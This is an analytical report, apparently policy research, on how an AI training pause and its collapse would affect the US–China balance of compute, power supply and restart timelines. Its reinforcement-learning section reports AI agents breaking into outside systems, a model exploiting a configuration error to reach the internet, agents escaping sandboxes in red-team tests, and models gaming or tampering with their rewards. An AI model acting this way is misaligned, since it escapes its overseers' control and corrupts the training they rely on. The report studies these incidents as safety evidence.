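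The permits resumed in mid-November. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reported no public sign by 28 November that the grid halt had ended. ERCOT's findings are due on 10 December, and regulators will discuss them a week later. A developer with a finished building in Texas and no approval on 3 August may therefore wait more than four months, with its chips idle or running elsewhere.

The wait could get longer because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned on keeping approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. People in both parties opposed data centers over concerns about the grid, water and pollution from gas generators. Opposition extends beyond Texas. JPMorganChase cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centers in their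 own area.

The audit should at least give a better idea of how much demand is real. In September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects (66.4 GW) in its top tier and excluded 373 projects (302.2 GW) from the first study. The top tier alone would raise the state's peak by almost three-quarters. Outsiders will have trouble checking the list, because by 3 December only six of more than 400 projects were willing to publish their individual power and water use, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

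### Can American companies buy their way around the shortage?

Goldman Sachs has warned that the fragile American grid could severely limit the AI industry's growth, Fortune reported. The queues, the equipment delays and the Texas halt all support that warning. The slow growth in generation since 2019 is weaker evidence, because US demand for electricity grew little for most of that period.

The first argument on the other side is that AI companies can outbid almost any other customer for a turbine, a grid connection or an existing factory's supply, because power costs little compared with what their chips earn. An H100 draws about 1.5 kilowatts with its share of the server, according to an example in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. That much power costs 33 cents an hour at Silicon Valley's highest rate, while the chip rented for $2.35 an hour in March 2026. An AI company could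 therefore pay double or triple the normal price for power and still come out ahead.

Companies can also generate their own power, as SpaceXAI has done with gas turbines for its Memphis sites. Few companies have bought turbines on that scale, however, and those that try now will compete for limited production. Meta is putting up tents to house chips sooner, with a target of six months per site, according to TBPN Digest, but the chips need as much electricity in a tent as in a building.

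Recent growth suggests that chip buyers can find power quickly. The roughly 13 million H100e that companies, mostly American, bought in 2025 needed 14 to 20 GW, depending on the chips' efficiency. Nvidia's 2026 output alone needs 15 to 24 GW, so the industry has to add more power than it did last year, probably with the easiest connections already taken.

It's hard to say how many chips are waiting for power now. The gap between chips sold and chips running at the end of 2025 is in the millions, but it doesn't measure a power shortage. Epoch AI got its higher count of running chips by assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, and ordinary installation could explain all of that delay.

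Forecasts for the rest of the decade are hard to use. JPMorganChase writes that McKinsey, BCG and S&P Global expect American power demand to grow by 13–15% a year through 2030. That would nearly double the country's consumption in five years, so the figure more likely describes total growth over the period, or the growth of data centers alone. If it describes total growth, average demand would rise by about 75 GW by 2030. JPMorganChase expects data centers to account for two-thirds of future growth, or about 10 GW a year. If American companies took 71% of Nvidia's 2026 output, their share would need 10 to 17 GW, though they would install some of it abroad. On these rough numbers, the United States is somewhere between just keeping up and falling noticeably behind.

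### Does power cancel the chip lead?

The first half of the common view holds up well. China could power several times as many chips as it can make.

The second half is true only in a limited sense. Power may well decide how fast American compute grows, but it would have to be extremely scarce to slow that growth to China's level. American companies would need a little over 1 GW, including cooling, to match China's 2026 output of about 1.1 million H100e with new Nvidia chips. Colossus 2 alone already has more H100e than China will make this year. If the United States could power only a quarter of the 24 million H100e that its five largest buyers might receive in 2026, those buyers would still add about 6 million, more than five times China's output.

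A company without new power can also add compute by replacing its old chips. A site with 100 MW for computers can run about 67,000 H100s, or Blackwell systems with the compute of about 125,000 H100s. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. That figure is probably for the tasks that suit the chip best, but even half of it would more than double the compute of the Blackwell site. An American company that couldn't get more power could therefore keep growing for years, as long as new chips arrived. The old chips would go idle or move to a site with cheaper and less reliable power.

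Electricity could limit the size of the largest American run even while national compute kept rising, because a gigawatt at one site is much harder to get than ten connections of 100 MW. China would gain from this only if it filled a comparable site with its own chips, because the biggest American sites are already near or above a gigawatt. At the CloudMatrix rate, matching Colossus 2 would take about 2.7 GW for the computers and more chips than Huawei makes in a year and a half.

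### Would a pause let the American grid catch up?

If chip production continued during a pause, the pause probably wouldn't ease power constraints. Nvidia would keep shipping chips, companies would use them for inference, and demand for power would keep rising much as before. There would be some relief if the rules banned training and customers didn't want all the extra inference, because idle chips draw little power. Companies would then have sites with spare electricity when training resumed. American buyers would also have time to replace older chips with newer ones on their existing power connections.

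A hardware-freeze pause would help the grid much more. Power projects take years and chips take months, so halting chip production and installation would let the turbines, transformers and lines already on order catch up. If the grid added 10 GW a year for data centers, a two-year freeze would leave 20 GW ready. Nvidia would deliver at most about 13 million H100e in the first year after the freeze, and those would need 8 to 14 GW, so chips would limit both countries that year. The United States would benefit more, since China wasn't short of power to begin with.

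This depends on companies paying for electricity they couldn't use. Under the standard contract that Texas regulators proposed in November, a large customer would pay the full cost of its connection and a minimum bill based on its contracted peak demand. In some circumstances ERCOT could give the customer's transmission capacity to others, according to National Law Review. Companies facing a freeze of unknown length would probably cancel some projects, and turbine makers would sell the freed production slots to other buyers, perhaps abroad. China's utilities would have less reason to stop building, because they are building for factories, homes and electric cars as well as AI.

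The US government could protect the American projects by paying to keep them going. It has already gone partway under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, by using a national energy emergency to speed up power for data centers and looking for federal land to build them on. It would have more difficulty in Texas, because the state's grid is largely outside federal regulation.

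## The steps from the end of a pause to a finished model

A lab that already had chips, buildings and power could start work on the day a pause ended, but it would need months to finish a model. It would have to reclaim its chips from customers, get the chips working together and test its plans on small runs before it began the main training. Then it would have to correct and check the model. More chips would speed up some of this work, but the rest depends on engineers, reviewers and software.

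### The sequence

| Step | Likely time | Do more chips shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Take chips off inference | Hours to 2 weeks | Only if some are idle |
| Link and test the cluster | Days to 2 months | No, a bigger cluster takes longer |
| Small trial runs | 2 to 6 weeks | Partly |
| Main training | 1 to 6 months or more | Yes, up to a point |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 weeks to 3 months | Partly |
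| Safety testing | 2 weeks to 4 months | Very little |
| Release | Days to weeks | Only by serving more customers |

These are rough estimates for an experienced lab. The steps overlap, so adding up the column would overstate the total time. During the main run, a lab can already test the partly trained model for dangerous abilities or prepare reinforcement learning tasks.

Moving chips off inference is technically easy. A server finishes its current requests, usually within minutes, and then loads the training software. The delay would come from contracts. If the pause had forced labs to use all their compute to serve outside customers, they would have sold much of it on contracts lasting months or a year, which they would have to break or wait out. Weak demand would make this easier. Customers have spent less than OpenAI expected on GPT-6.2, the model it launched in November, while the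 company has committed to about $750 billion of computing capacity by the end of the decade, according to Expansión's *OpenAI no logra generar los ingresos que esperaba y enciende las alarmas* (2026). A company in that position would probably have some idle chips to move first.

To test a cluster, engineers run the same calculation on every chip, compare the answers and speeds, and replace faulty chips and cables. Then they test the network under a full training load. This might take only days at a site where a company trained models before the pause, but it could take much longer at a site filled with chips during the pause, because a company expecting to run only inference has little reason to pay for the fast network that training needs.

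To choose settings for the full-size run, engineers train a series of small models, measure how the results improve with size, and predict how the full-size model will behave. More chips let them run more trials at once, but they often need the results of one batch to choose the next. A pause that allowed small runs would let both countries do much of this work before the pause ended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Runs of that size can reveal many software bugs but are too small to show how a frontier model will behave.

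### Main training and its interruptions

The length of the main run, which labs call pretraining, follows from simple arithmetic:

days = FLOP ÷ (H100e × 10^15 × fraction of rated speed × 86,400)

Doubling the number of chips halves the training time if the chips keep running at the same fraction of their rated speed. In practice that fraction falls, because a bigger cluster spends more time exchanging data and breaks down more often. To use more chips, a lab usually increases the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between updates to its weights. Beyond a certain batch size, the extra text adds little to each update, so the additional chips do mostly redundant work.

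American labs now publish little about how their largest runs go. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 model is still one of the most detailed accounts. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Meta still kept the run going more than 90% of the time, so the average stop lost less than 20 minutes of training.

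At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every 30 minutes. If each stop still took 20 minutes, the run would lose 40% of its time. Labs with larger clusters therefore need to recover faster, for example by saving copies of the model more often and keeping spare servers ready. A team that hadn't operated a cluster this large for two years would probably have to relearn some of these methods.

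A lab can skip pretraining by applying new reinforcement learning to a base model from an earlier pretraining run. OpenAI recently published a measure of how well its base models predict unseen text. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on that measure, and concludes that OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. If so, a lab could produce a much better model after a pause without new pretraining.

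That option has since become less attractive. OpenAI's base models began improving again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the gain was large. The measure has weaknesses, since a change in how a model splits text into tokens can shift the score, and OpenAI says it tested on a small amount of text. Even so, the data suggest the United States would start from a stronger position, because OpenAI already has an unreleased base model that scores better than GPT-6.2's.

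### Reinforcement learning and the pauses of 2026

Reinforcement learning (RL) takes place in environments, each combining a task with a program that scores the result. Extra chips let the model make more attempts at once, but each round of updates must wait for the previous one to finish. People also have to check the environments, because a flawed one can reward cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped part of their RL training in 2026, and their accounts are the closest available evidence of what a restart would involve.

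| Company and period | What stopped | How long | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks | Resumed |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Most RL had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
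| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Due to start in January |

The first pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers still had to move a significant number of workloads to more secure systems on 18 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

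OpenAI resumed its largest training run late in its restart, on 28 August, after using smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, reports that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. If a national restart followed this pattern, the first training runs would begin within days, but a frontier run might start weeks later.

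OpenAI paused RL training and internal inference in September after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network and resumed the paused work 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The launch of GPT-6.2 in November is weak evidence of a quick recovery, because OpenAI may have done most of the training before September.

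A pause in training can take time to affect products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he still expected to launch a new model soon despite the August hold, but that the hold would affect later releases, 刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Restarted training would also take time to lead to new releases, and both countries might release models they had nearly finished before the pause. A release in the first weeks would therefore be weak evidence of which side was restarting faster.

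Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the best evidence of how long it takes to review RL environments. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month to rebuild the system behind them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Every repaired environment then had to pass a new review. In February Anthropic had also discarded three days of RL on its Mythos Preview model after the model began to game its rewards. The loss was small because the team noticed the problem early and had saved a copy of the model from before it began.

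Labs could do most of this review during a pause, since writing and testing an environment takes little compute. Skipping it would save weeks after the pause collapsed but could produce a dangerous model. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, and it tampered with its own reward.

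Monitoring also takes compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Since RL is mostly inference, a lab that monitored all of it might need up to a fifth more chips or time. A Chinese lab that skipped monitoring would make up for some of its hardware disadvantage, but far from all of it.

Safety testing takes weeks even when a company is in a hurry. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, 25 days later, it had decided that its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Neither delay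 shows the minimum time before a model can be used, because the companies could use theirs internally in the meantime, and a government that wanted a powerful model for its own use could also begin before a public release.

### From one company to a whole country

These cases show that a lab with its chips and staff in place can resume most training within days or weeks, much of which goes to security engineering and review. None of the labs in these cases had to find more chips. The first American runs after a short national pause would therefore probably begin within a month or so.

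A long pause would be harder to recover from than the company pauses, in which small experiments continued, the chips stayed in the same clusters, and the engineers stayed at the company. On 30 November, for example, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining from November to January to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research runs continue and will make up for part of the delay, and Anthropic will extend the pause if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

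The company also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Moving them back should be easy after a six-week pause. After two years, some would have left, perhaps for a lab in a country outside the agreement, and the rest would have to learn new chips and methods.

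Outsiders also can't check how much the pauses delayed development. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one model and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. If so, the pause caused little delay. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month on 26 October, and finds this fairly convincing evidence that the company rescheduled something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But only Anthropic knows the original start date.

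Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions by companies. The lack of verification also makes these pauses weaker evidence of how long a restart would take. Each company chose when to stop and set its own conditions for resuming, so the 11 days in September measure how quickly OpenAI met its own standard. If a treaty collapsed, a government might tell labs to resume before they met any standard. All of these companies are American, so their pauses are not evidence of how long a Chinese lab using Huawei chips would need.

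### CUDA, CANN and training on Ascend

By the end of 2026 China will have about 2.9 million H100e of computing power on its own soil, roughly 2 million of it from Chinese-made chips. How useful those chips are for training depends largely on their software.

Researchers usually write a model in PyTorch, a free toolkit that works with many kinds of chips. PyTorch passes each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, to a routine that engineers have tuned for the chip. On Nvidia chips, those routines are part of CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia launched in 2007. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN. Both platforms also include tools for finding errors and moving data between chips. Nvidia has had many more years, and many more outside users, to find the faults in CUDA. In August 2025 Huawei said it would make CANN open source, which should help outside engineers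 find and fix bugs.

Common operations work on both Nvidia and Huawei's Ascend chips, but frontier labs keep changing their model designs, and new designs often need new routines. For Nvidia chips, someone has often already written the routine or can write it with well-documented tools, while on Ascend the lab may need Huawei's help. A faulty routine can give slightly wrong results without crashing, so the model learns poorly and the team finds out days later. The team then has to work out whether the fault is in the model, the routine, a chip or the network.

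DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips is the best-known failure. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips after the success of R1. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on Ascend. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference, and R2 missed its planned May launch. That was more than a year ago, and both the chips and CANN have improved, but DeepSeek still plans to use the Ascends at its Ulanqab site only for inference.

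Several Chinese developers say they have trained models on Chinese chips. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a version of its Pangu model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascend chips. In January 2026 Zhipu said it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend chips. China Telecom says the same of its TeleChat3 language models, including one with 105 billion weights. Meituan claims to have used the most Chinese chips, 50,000.

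These claims are good evidence that Chinese chips can train large models, but much weaker evidence that China could train a frontier model on them quickly. The developers don't publish enough about failures and restarts to show how much time they lost, and an image generator is a much smaller job than a frontier language model. Matching 200,000 H100e would take about 250,000 Ascend 910Cs or 400,000 of the newer 950s, at least five times as many chips as Meituan claims to have used. Training runs on more chips also stop more often. At the rate Meta recorded, a run on 400,000 chips would stop about every eight minutes, while a run on an American cluster of 500,000 H100e, which would contain about 200,000 Blackwell chips, would stop about every 15 minutes.

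American labs also have a software problem, though a smaller one. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips don't use CUDA, but Google and Anthropic have trained models on them for years, so most of the adaptation is done. But if the pause allowed chip production to continue, many of the newest Nvidia chips would have been used only for inference. Their first frontier training run would probably reveal faults that didn't appear during inference, which could delay training by a few weeks.

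A pause could help China narrow the gap if it allowed small training runs, because engineers can write and check most CANN routines on a few hundred chips. They would have to wait until the pause ended to find the faults that appear only when tens of thousands of chips train together.

### A timeline for each side

This example assumes that a short pause collapses at the end of 2026 and that neither side adds chips afterwards. It also assumes that each side needs 10^27 FLOP of pretraining and another 10^27 of RL to beat the best existing model. These figures are guesses because no leading lab publishes its totals, but an equal split seems reasonable now that American firms use more than half of their training compute for RL and related methods.

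On the American side, one lab uses 500,000 H100e, about half the capacity of Stargate Abilene, at a single site for both pretraining and RL. The chips run at 40% of their rated speed, which allows for failures. The Chinese side is a national effort that uses 200,000 H100e at one site for pretraining and 400,000 across several sites for RL, all at 30% of rated speed. These assumptions are generous to China, because the main site would be two and a half times as large as Huawei's Horinger campus was in August, and the RL stage would need slightly more chips than China's leading labs seem to have now.

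| Step | American lab | Chinese national effort |
|---|---|---|
| Take chips off inference | Days 0–14 | Days 0–7 |
| Link and test the cluster | Days 14–28 | Days 7–49 |
| Small trial runs | Days 28–49 | Days 49–77 |
| Main training | Days 49–107 | Days 77–270 |
| Reinforcement learning | Days 107–165 | Days 270–366 |
| Safety testing | Days 165–190 | Days 366–380 |

China gets its chips back sooner because Beijing can order companies to hand them over, while an American lab has to deal with its customers' contracts. China then spends longer testing the cluster because it uses more chips and runs them on CANN, Huawei's chip software. The American figure for safety testing comes from Astra's 25 days. The Chinese figure is shorter, on the assumption that a government in a race would accept less testing.

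In this example, the American lab finishes training after about five and a half months and the Chinese effort after about a year. Preparation accounts for 28 days of the 201-day difference and computing time for the rest, so China couldn't overtake the United States just by preparing faster. Even if it had finished preparing before day zero, training would still take 289 days.

The amount of compute the job takes matters more. If beating the best model took half as much compute, the American lab would finish on about day 107 and China on about day 222. If it took twice as much, they would finish on days 281 and 655. China could finish first only if it began training on day zero and the whole job took less than about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over a quarter of what the example assumes.

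Skipping pretraining by starting from an existing base model would narrow the gap. The American lab would finish RL on day 107 and the Chinese effort on day 173. But the dates in the table are based on equally good base models. The American one would probably be better, so a Chinese lab might need much more RL to reach the same level.

The Chinese schedule is also more fragile. If the Ascend run failed four months into main training and the team fell back on 100,000 H100e of Nvidia chips running at 40% of rated speed, pretraining from scratch would take another nine and a half months. RL and safety testing would follow, and the model would be ready nearly 20 months after the pause ended. A similar failure on the American side would cause less delay, because several labs would be training at once and the others could carry on.

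American safety rules could slow American labs without changing which side finishes first. Monitoring all RL would add at most 12 days, based on OpenAI's estimate of the overhead. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next, and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches. Even with a 90-day wait, an American lab could start using its new model to help build the next by about day 255, when the Chinese effort would still be in its main training run.

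## How the length of a pause changes the balance of computing power

The longer chip factories keep running during a pause, the less each side's initial stock of chips matters. A simple model shows how fast the balance of computing power would shift and by how many months this would change the lead.

### Stock plus flow

For each side,

compute at restart = stock + yearly output × years of pause − chips that have failed

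Suppose the American side starts with 14 million H100e, the amount the five American tech giants owned at the end of 2025. China starts with 2 million, the estimate for chips inside the country, rounded up. Nvidia adds 23 million a year and Huawei adds 0.88 million, their expected 2026 output. All of Nvidia's chips go to the American side, output stays constant, and for now no chips fail.

| Length of pause | American side (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | Ratio |
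|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 2 | 7.0 |
| 6 months | 25.5 | 2.4 | 10.5 |
| 1 year | 37 | 2.9 | 12.8 |
| 2 years | 60 | 3.8 | 16.0 |
| 5 years | 129 | 6.4 | 20.2 |

The ratio of the two flows is 23 to 0.88, or about 26 to 1, and the total ratio drifts towards it:

ratio = 7 × (share of China's chips that are old) + 26 × (share that are new)

After a one-year pause, 31% of China's chips are new, and the US has 12.8 times as much computing power as China. That ratio moves toward 26, the ratio of American to Chinese chip production, and is halfway there after about 2.3 years, when China has made as many chips as it started with. A pause therefore widens the American advantage if the US leads by more in chip production than in the chips each country already has, and narrows it if the US leads by less.

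Chip failures make the US-to-China ratio shift faster because they remove older chips. If both sides lost 5% of their chips a year, the ratio would be 16.3 after two years. If China lost 10% a year and the United States 5%, it would be 17.5.

A pause starting in January 2027 would widen the gap in computing power much less than the table suggests, because most of the widening would have happened before the pause. Chip makers have already delivered most of the first year's output in the table, while training continued. By the end of 2026, the five American companies should own about 38 million H100e and China about 2.9 million, a ratio of 13 to 1. With 24 million new H100e a year for the five companies and 1.1 million for all Chinese chip makers, two more years would raise the ratio only to about 17 to 1.

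However, Nvidia's output is unlikely to stay constant. Epoch AI expects it to approach 100 million H100e in 2028. If Nvidia made 48 million in 2027, about halfway in percentage terms, and China made 1.2 million in each of the two years, the ratio at the end of 2028 would be about 35 to 1.

China's supply could also be larger than Huawei's output. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards this year for AI work. These cards fall just under the export limits. If each had a quarter of an H100's speed, which is only a guess, they would add 250,000 H100e. Together with smuggled chips and the output of smaller Chinese chip makers, they might double Huawei's 0.88 million. The ratio would still rise from 7, because China would need about 3.3 million new H100e a year to keep it there while Nvidia made 23 million.

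### A freeze on hardware

If a pause froze hardware, neither country would add chips, so only chip failures would change the ratio of US to Chinese computing power. If China lost 10% of its chips a year and the United States lost 5%, the ratio would rise from about 7 to 7.8 after two years.

The two kinds of pause would therefore have very different effects. With those failure rates, a two-year freeze would leave the United States with about 13 million H100e instead of 57 million, and China with 1.6 million instead of 3.3 million. This would reduce the compute available for a sprint by nearly four-fifths in the United States and about half in China. Beijing has more reason than Washington to want a freeze, though it would also stop China from building up its own chip industry.

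Much of the freeze's effect would wear off once new chips began to arrive, about five months after it ended. If both sides immediately resumed adding chips at their 2026 rates, the ratio of US to Chinese computing power would rise from 7 to about 11 within a year of the restart. China's best chance would be to finish a model in those first five months. That looks unlikely, because in the timeline for a collapsed pause the Chinese effort needed about a year even under generous assumptions.

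### How much trade would hold the ratio steady?

In an open-trade pause, some of Nvidia's output would go to China. Sending a chip to China changes the ratio twice, because the American side loses it and China gains it. The share x that keeps the ratio at a chosen value R is

x = (F_US − R × F_China) ÷ (F_US × (1 + R))

where F is each side's yearly output. With R at 7 and the flows above, x is 16.84 ÷ 184, or about 9%. That is 2.1 million H100e a year, more than three times the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. The length of the pause doesn't matter, because the new chips would arrive in the same proportion as the old ones.

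| Share of Nvidia's output sent to China | Ratio after two years | Ratio it drifts towards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 26 |
| 9% | 7.0 | 7 |
| 20% | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 33% | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Under the present H200 rule, sales to China may reach half of sales to American customers. The last row shows what would happen if the two governments extended that rule to everything Nvidia makes. The American side would still stay ahead. China would get as many new chips as the United States only if it received about 48% of Nvidia's output.

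A 9% share is only slightly more than China has probably been getting already. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the American advantage in access to compute is only about 10 to 1 because of approved sales, smuggling, foreign foundries and cloud rental. Under the formula, those figures imply that China has been getting the use of 7% to 8% of the other side's output. This calculation is rough because it treats today's stocks as if they had fully adjusted to today's flows, but it suggests that the 26-to-1 flow ratio depends on export controls working better during a pause than they have so far.

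Selling memory to Huawei would have a similar effect. With enough memory to make the 4 million H100e a year that SemiAnalysis thought possible, Huawei would produce more than a sixth as much computing power as Nvidia, and the ratio would slowly fall below 7. The ratio would fall faster if the memory came out of Nvidia's own supply, which seems likely during a global shortage.

### Five years, with China's best case

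Over five years, the assumption of constant output is hard to defend for either side. The next table assumes that Huawei's output grows by a factor of about 2.1 each year from 2026, reaching 18 million H100e in 2030, the top of Epoch AI's optimistic range. Nvidia's output reaches 100 million H100e in 2028 and stays there. Both sides start the pause with their stocks at the end of 2025.

| End of year | American side (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | Ratio |
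|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 37 | 2.9 | 13 |
| 2027 | 85 | 4.8 | 18 |
| 2028 | 185 | 8.7 | 21 |
| 2029 | 285 | 17 | 17 |
| 2030 | 385 | 35 | 11 |

The ratio peaks in 2028 and then falls, because by 2030 Nvidia makes only 5.6 times as much as Huawei. So a long pause could help China even though a short one hurts it, if Chinese memory production grows very quickly. But these numbers heavily favour China. They assume Huawei makes 4 million H100e in 2028, about four times what Epoch expects it to make with Chinese memory alone. If Huawei made 1 million that year and still reached 18 million in 2030, the final ratio would be about 14. Nvidia is also unlikely to go two years without increasing its output.

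Limits on electricity could reduce the American total by more than Huawei's growth does. On a rough reading of American power forecasts, data centers will get about 10 GW more each year. IFP cites a projection by the Electric Power Research Institute that data centers will use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% in 2024. At today's level of generation, that would add about 4 to 11 GW a year, so 10 GW is near the top of the range.

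If Nvidia's Rubin chips do 2.7 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, half the improvement Nvidia claims, an H100e would need about 0.39 kW, including cooling. The 100 million H100e that Nvidia might make in 2028 would then need 38 GW, nearly four times what the grid might add that year. Over five years, 50 GW of new power would run about 130 million H100e. Refitting the 21 GW that the original 14 million H100e use would support about 55 million more. The American side would have about 185 million H100e running instead of 385 million, and its ratio with China would be about 5 to 1.

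Even a five-year pause, combined with the best case for Huawei and a slow American grid, would only reduce the American side's lead from seven times China's compute to five times. American companies could also install chips in other countries. If chip efficiency did not improve at all, the American side could run only about 62 million H100e, less than twice China's total, but Rubin makes that case unrealistic.

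If Huawei's 33 million new H100e were as efficient as the CloudMatrix, they would need nearly 80 GW including cooling, or about a third of the growth in China's electricity supply over the five years.

The same 10 GW limit makes little difference in a short pause. At Blackwell's efficiency, the American side could still add 9.6 million H100e a year, 11 times Huawei's output. The ratio of American to Chinese computing power would therefore rise from 7 to nearly 9 in two years.

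### From ratios to months

A lead of 16 to 1 in chips doesn't mean models 16 times as good. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so a side can give up a large share of its chips and lose less ground than one might expect. The usual way to turn a ratio into time is to ask how long the trailing side would need to grow into the leader's present position:

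lead in months = log(ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute) × 12

Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If a company has four times as many chips as a year ago and gets three times as much out of each, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, which implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. At that rate, every doubling of the ratio adds 3.2 months. IFP's newer report equates a 10-fold advantage with a lead of 8 months and says that stopping distillation could add 7 months. If a 10-fold advantage were worth the combined 15 months, effective compute would be growing only about 6.3-fold a year. The same report also says that training efficiency may be rising at least 10-fold a year. Multiplying that by the fourfold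 yearly growth in OpenAI's chips would give 40-fold growth in effective compute. The table uses all three growth rates for effective compute: 6.3-fold, 13-fold and 40-fold.

| Ratio | Growth of 6.3× a year | Growth of 13× a year | Growth of 40× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (no pause) | 12.7 months | 9.1 months | 6.3 months |
| 12.8 (one year) | 16.6 months | 11.9 months | 8.3 months |
| 16 (two years) | 18.0 months | 13.0 months | 9.0 months |

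The changes down each column are more reliable than the values themselves. The model counts all the chips each country holds, while the 16-to-1 figure compares top labs, so their starting ratios differ. But multiplying either ratio by 2.3, as a two-year pause does, adds the same 3.9 months to the lead in the middle column. If the labs began at 16 to 1 and kept the same share of their country's chips, their ratio would reach about 37 to 1 and the lead about 17 months.

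For a two-year pause that began in January 2027, the gain would be smaller. If the US advantage in computing power grew from 13:1 to 17:1, its lead would increase by 1.2 months. If the advantage grew to 35:1, assuming Nvidia's output keeps climbing, the lead would increase by 4.6 months. Epoch AI finds that the gap between Chinese and American models has varied between 4 and 14 months, so a single release could hide the effect of a two-year pause.

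### Why the same ratio can mean a shorter lead

The lead in months shrinks as progress speeds up, even if the ratio of effective compute between the two sides stays the same. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, a 16-fold advantage equals a 13-month lead. If the pace doubled, so that six months brought as much growth as a year does now, the same advantage would equal a 6.5-month lead. American models would be just as far ahead in ability at any given moment, but American labs would have half as long to test or use a new model before a Chinese lab had one like it.

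A long pause could increase the American advantage in chips but shorten the American lead in time, because both sides would restart with chips that had piled up unused for training. In the earlier example of a short pause, an American lab needed 116 days of training and reinforcement learning to beat the best existing model, and a Chinese national effort needed 289. In the model, two years of continued production leave the United States with 4.3 times as many chips as before and China with 1.9 times as many. If each side used the same share of its chips as before and the bigger clusters worked equally well, the American lab would need 27 days of computing and the Chinese effort about 154. The ratio in chips would have more than doubled, yet the difference in computing time would fall from 173 days to 127. This is because nobody would have released a better model during the pause, so China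 would need a smaller fraction of its new compute to pass the old one.

This advantage for China would end with the first American release. From then on, the best existing model would be a new American one, trained on far more compute, and the ratio would matter again.

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the trailing side's present level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the trailing side will take to reach the leader's present level. Published figures such as Epoch's seven months are backward-looking, and a pause would distort them. If the best Chinese model matched an American one from seven months before the pause, the backward-looking gap would be 31 months after two years without training, even though neither side's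 models had changed. Only the forward-looking gap would help predict a sprint after the pause, and nobody can measure it in advance.

### What distillation is worth

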